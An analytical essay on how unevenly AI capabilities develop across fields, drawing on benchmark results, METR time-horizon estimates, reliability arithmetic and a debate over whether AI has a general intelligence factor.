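*Humanity's First Exam* contains 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

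Much of that drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. People would also make occasional mistakes, and the researchers had picked questions that models got wrong. So the 86% doesn't mean that the best models fail one in seven ordinary easy questions, though it still matters to an employer who wants to stop checking the answers.

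Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models on 2,876 questions about things people see easily, such as how many eggs three trays can hold, and also found consistent weaknesses.

The gap is wider for three-dimensional scenes. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested a range of models and 30 people on 13 tasks. The people averaged 70.0% and the best model 51.5%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 36.7%. On one task, the people scored 93.3% and no model scored above 7.2%. Models often judged the individual parts of a scene correctly but still got the exact answer wrong.

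Models also differ in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this on factual questions that a model can't answer correctly, and in autumn 2026 it found wide differences between leading models. These models are all near the top in general capability, so capability can't explain much of the differences. They probably reflect how each company trains its models to respond when uncertain. If so, developers already know how to reduce the guessing, and the high rates are partly their choice.

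### How long a task models can do

Percentages from different benchmarks can't show how far apart two fields are, because each benchmark has its own difficulty. METR instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates this for several fields from existing benchmarks, with results up to about spring 2025:

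| Field | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest maths and science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or a website | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla's system) | measured differently | about 20 months |

METR estimates that computer use is about two years behind. This is consistent with a 50-fold difference, which is between five and six doublings, or just under two years at four months per doubling. Effective compute was growing about tenfold a year, so the lag corresponds to roughly 2 orders of magnitude of effective compute.

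The two fields were improving at similar rates, so the ratio between their horizons wasn't shrinking. The lag in years can still shrink if both speed up. A 50-fold difference takes more than three years to make up when horizons double every seven months, but less than a year when they double every two months. Driving was falling further behind. The horizon of Tesla's system took 20 months to double, and in that time the horizon on contest maths, which doubled about every three months, would have grown a hundredfold.

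These estimates are rough, and the benchmarks leave out most of the economy. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks hardly cover the key skills of either. It also expects real tasks to be harder than benchmark tasks in the same field, because benchmark tasks are easy to run and mark, and therefore easy to train models on.

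In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (updated to May 2026), METR expects time horizons across all paid work to range over several orders of magnitude. If "several" means three, the best field is ten doublings ahead of the worst. At four to seven months per doubling, that gap is about 3 to 6 years, or 3.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute if effective compute grows tenfold a year. Davidson's best guess of 4 orders of magnitude is within that range. The calculation assumes that the slow fields improve as fast as software does, which is optimistic. But a field where most tasks are short could be automated at a short horizon.

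Nobody has published a newer comparison on the same scale that would show whether the spread has narrowed since 2025. AI competence in software has become hard to measure. METR warns that its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours.

The spread also depends on how reliable the work has to be. Huxiu reports that the length of task GPT-6 can complete falls from 12 hours at 50% reliability to 70 minutes at 80%. That tenfold drop is a little over three doublings. If each doubling takes four months, a job that needs 80% reliability is about a year behind one that needs 50%. If the curve kept the same shape, 99% reliability would limit the model to tasks that take a person about 20 seconds. That figure is only an illustration, because METR doesn't report 99% horizons, which would be too sensitive to flawed tasks. The acceptable error rate varies widely between jobs, and this alone could spread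 their automation over several years.

On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant relation between what a job paid and how well OpenAI's o1 did on it. Forecasters who weight tasks by economic value, as Davidson does, therefore can't assume that AI will master the most valuable ones last.

### Paid work and tasks that nobody can mark

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, both tests for AI agents. The scores could differ because the model's abilities are uneven or because some tests are harder than others, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. According to EconoTimes (2026),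 OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks from many occupations.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus calls the model impressive but suspects that it will do best where answers can be verified and have many problems with open-ended work.

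Such a gap is expected if much of the progress comes from reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answers. Consistent with this, METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when the marking covered the overall quality of the work and not only whether it passed automatic tests.

Huxiu describes an AI system that ran a small shop in San Francisco, fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without question and lost $62,000 in four months. Plenty of shops run by people also lose money at first, so the loss alone isn't strong evidence of uneven competence. The unpaid rent and unquestioned leave are odder mistakes for a system with so much knowledge of business.

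The evidence for a gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended work is stronger than the evidence that the gap is growing. Researchers can easily measure progress on checkable tasks by counting correct answers. Open-ended work has few good tests, so improvement there could go unrecorded for some time.

### The order in which abilities arrived

A 2023 post on LessWrong argued that there is no IQ for AI. Knowing that a person has an IQ of 150 lets us make useful guesses about what that person could learn to do. According to the post, nothing similar works for machines, because AI capabilities "have always come in the wrong order". People once considered chess and logic the highest forms of thought, and later art and language. Machines became very good at all of them while still lacking abilities that a child has. Language models in 2023 could write essays but miscounted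 the letter i in "inconspicuous". The post argued that if AI had a g, researchers should have been able to predict which abilities would come next, but each new model surprised them.

A commenter replied that this is too strict a requirement for g. Skills are correlated if a model that gets better at one task tends to get better at many others, even if nobody knows the order in advance. The commenter thought the surprises were evidence for a general factor, because researchers working on one thing found that a whole set of other abilities had improved.

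The reply is right about correlations, and later benchmark studies have confirmed it. But the post's observation is still a valid objection to the threshold. The order in which machines gain abilities depends on how hard the tasks are for machines, and the surprises show that difficulty for humans predicts this poorly.

They also disagreed about warnings. The post claimed that people who expect minor AI disasters to come first, and alert everyone in time, are relying on an imaginary AI IQ that rises steadily through levels people would notice. The commenter pointed out that a strong general factor would make such warnings less likely, because if dangerous skills improve together, a model is less likely to show one before it has the rest. Uneven skills are somewhat reassuring in this respect, but only if the first to arrive are among the less dangerous.

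### How fast weak areas catch up

Some of the worst weaknesses have disappeared within months, which is the best evidence for a narrow gap. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored under 1%, according to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in one setup and 62.7% in another, and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

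The scoring exaggerates the jump. It divides the number of actions a person needs by the number the model needs, then squares the result. A model that solved everything would score 25% if it needed twice as many actions as a person, and 1% if it needed ten times as many. A model with a fair amount of ability could therefore score near zero. Even so, beating the median person on nearly every level is a real change.

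Models have also improved on other tests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the yearly contest on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24% to 91%. The website for SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions and trick questions, used to say that ordinary people beat every model, but that claim is now crossed out. The human average was 83.7%, based on only nine people. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on *Humanity's First Exam*, even though the researchers had chosen its questions because models a few months older failed them.

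Tests like these also distort the overall picture, because researchers build new benchmarks around whatever current models fail at. Researchers will keep finding weaknesses to list for as long as any remain, and the list would look much the same whether or not the weaknesses were shrinking.

A few faults may cause many of the failures. The two ARC-AGI-3 setups used the same model. In the standard one, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. In the other, it also kept its earlier reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. This better access to its past work raised the score by 37 points.

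Reliability could have an even broader effect. Suppose that a task requires every one of its steps to go right, and that errors are independent:

| Steps in the task | Success with a 3% error rate per step | Success with a 0.3% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 5% | 74% |
| 500 | almost 0% | 22% |

Cutting errors tenfold makes the 100-step tasks feasible at the same time in every field where the lower error rate applies. This is close to what premise 5 requires, and it can happen without a single capacity behind all of a model's skills. Real systems can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than the table implies.

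Perception is a less convincing example of a single fault that limits performance on everything. METR cites the finding that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of failures on the original OSWorld, which suggests that fixing one problem would prevent most of them. But models were about as far behind on WebArena, where they could read web pages as text and didn't depend on vision, so something else was holding them back there. "Vision" also seems to cover several skills that don't all improve together, since the task on which no model exceeded 7.2% came from a set in which the best model averaged 51.5%.

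Nearly all of the quick recoveries were on tests that a program can mark, so they are weak evidence about work such as running a shop or a hospital ward. If most jobs include some work like this, better vision and fewer errors would let AI do many new tasks at around the same time but would not fully automate the jobs.
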